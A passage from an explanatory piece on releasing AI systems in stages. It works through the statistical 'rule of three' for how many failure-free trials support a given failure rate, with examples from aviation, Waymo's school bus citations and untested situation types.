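unfamiliar situations, and current detectors miss many of them.

### Releasing systems in stages

In staged deployment, developers test a system widely, use it first where errors do little harm, and move it to more important work as they find and fix its problems. Shah and colleagues say that developers of self-driving cars follow this strategy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it deploys an agent beyond a closed trial. They would hold agents that work alone to a higher standard. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but may be unacceptable when nobody does.

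Developers then have to decide how long a system should run without failing before they promote it. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

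(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

If one trial fails, testers need more trials, about 4.7 million in total, to support a failure rate of one in a million.

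The last row matters because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, the American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to demonstrate that by testing alone. Engineers can demonstrate it with far less testing if a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour. Showing that each part fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes only 300,000 hours of testing per part, and both would then fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Developers can't easily do this with a neural network, because it doesn't divide into parts with separate failure rates. A second copy of the network wouldn't be independent, because it would make the same mistakes.

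Waymo's school bus problem shows how the rule works in practice. The faulty software led to about one citation for every 1.5 million miles. To rule out a rate that high, the company would have needed 4.5 million miles without a citation. Its fleet covers that distance in a little over two weeks, but only if every car runs the new software on public roads, so the company would in effect have had to release the software to test it. Each later update changes the software again, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero.

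The rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Running the same 1,000 test cases 3,000 times does not amount to 3 million trials, and even 3 million different cases are not enough if they all leave out the same type of situation. Suppose one situation in 10,000 in actual use is of a type that was never tested, and the system always fails on it. The true failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the maximum the test seemed to establish. This is how Bhatia's puzzle-solving model could pass nearly every random test and still fail on the easiest boards.

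Staged deployment makes this worse in one respect, because each stage differs from the one before. A coding agent might delete thousands of databases correctly on test servers, where every database is disposable. Its developers learn almost nothing from that record about whether it will recognise a live database on a company's real systems. They can reduce the difference by taking smaller steps, such as letting the agent read live data before it can change any. But the agent will still face a new situation when it is first allowed to delete something permanently.

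The method works well when failures show up early and do limited harm, as Waymo's did with school buses. Developers of a missile warning system can't rely on it, because the system can run for years without a real attack and a false alarm could start a war. They can simulate attacks and false alarms, but only the kinds they have thought of, which may not include sunlight reflected from high clouds.
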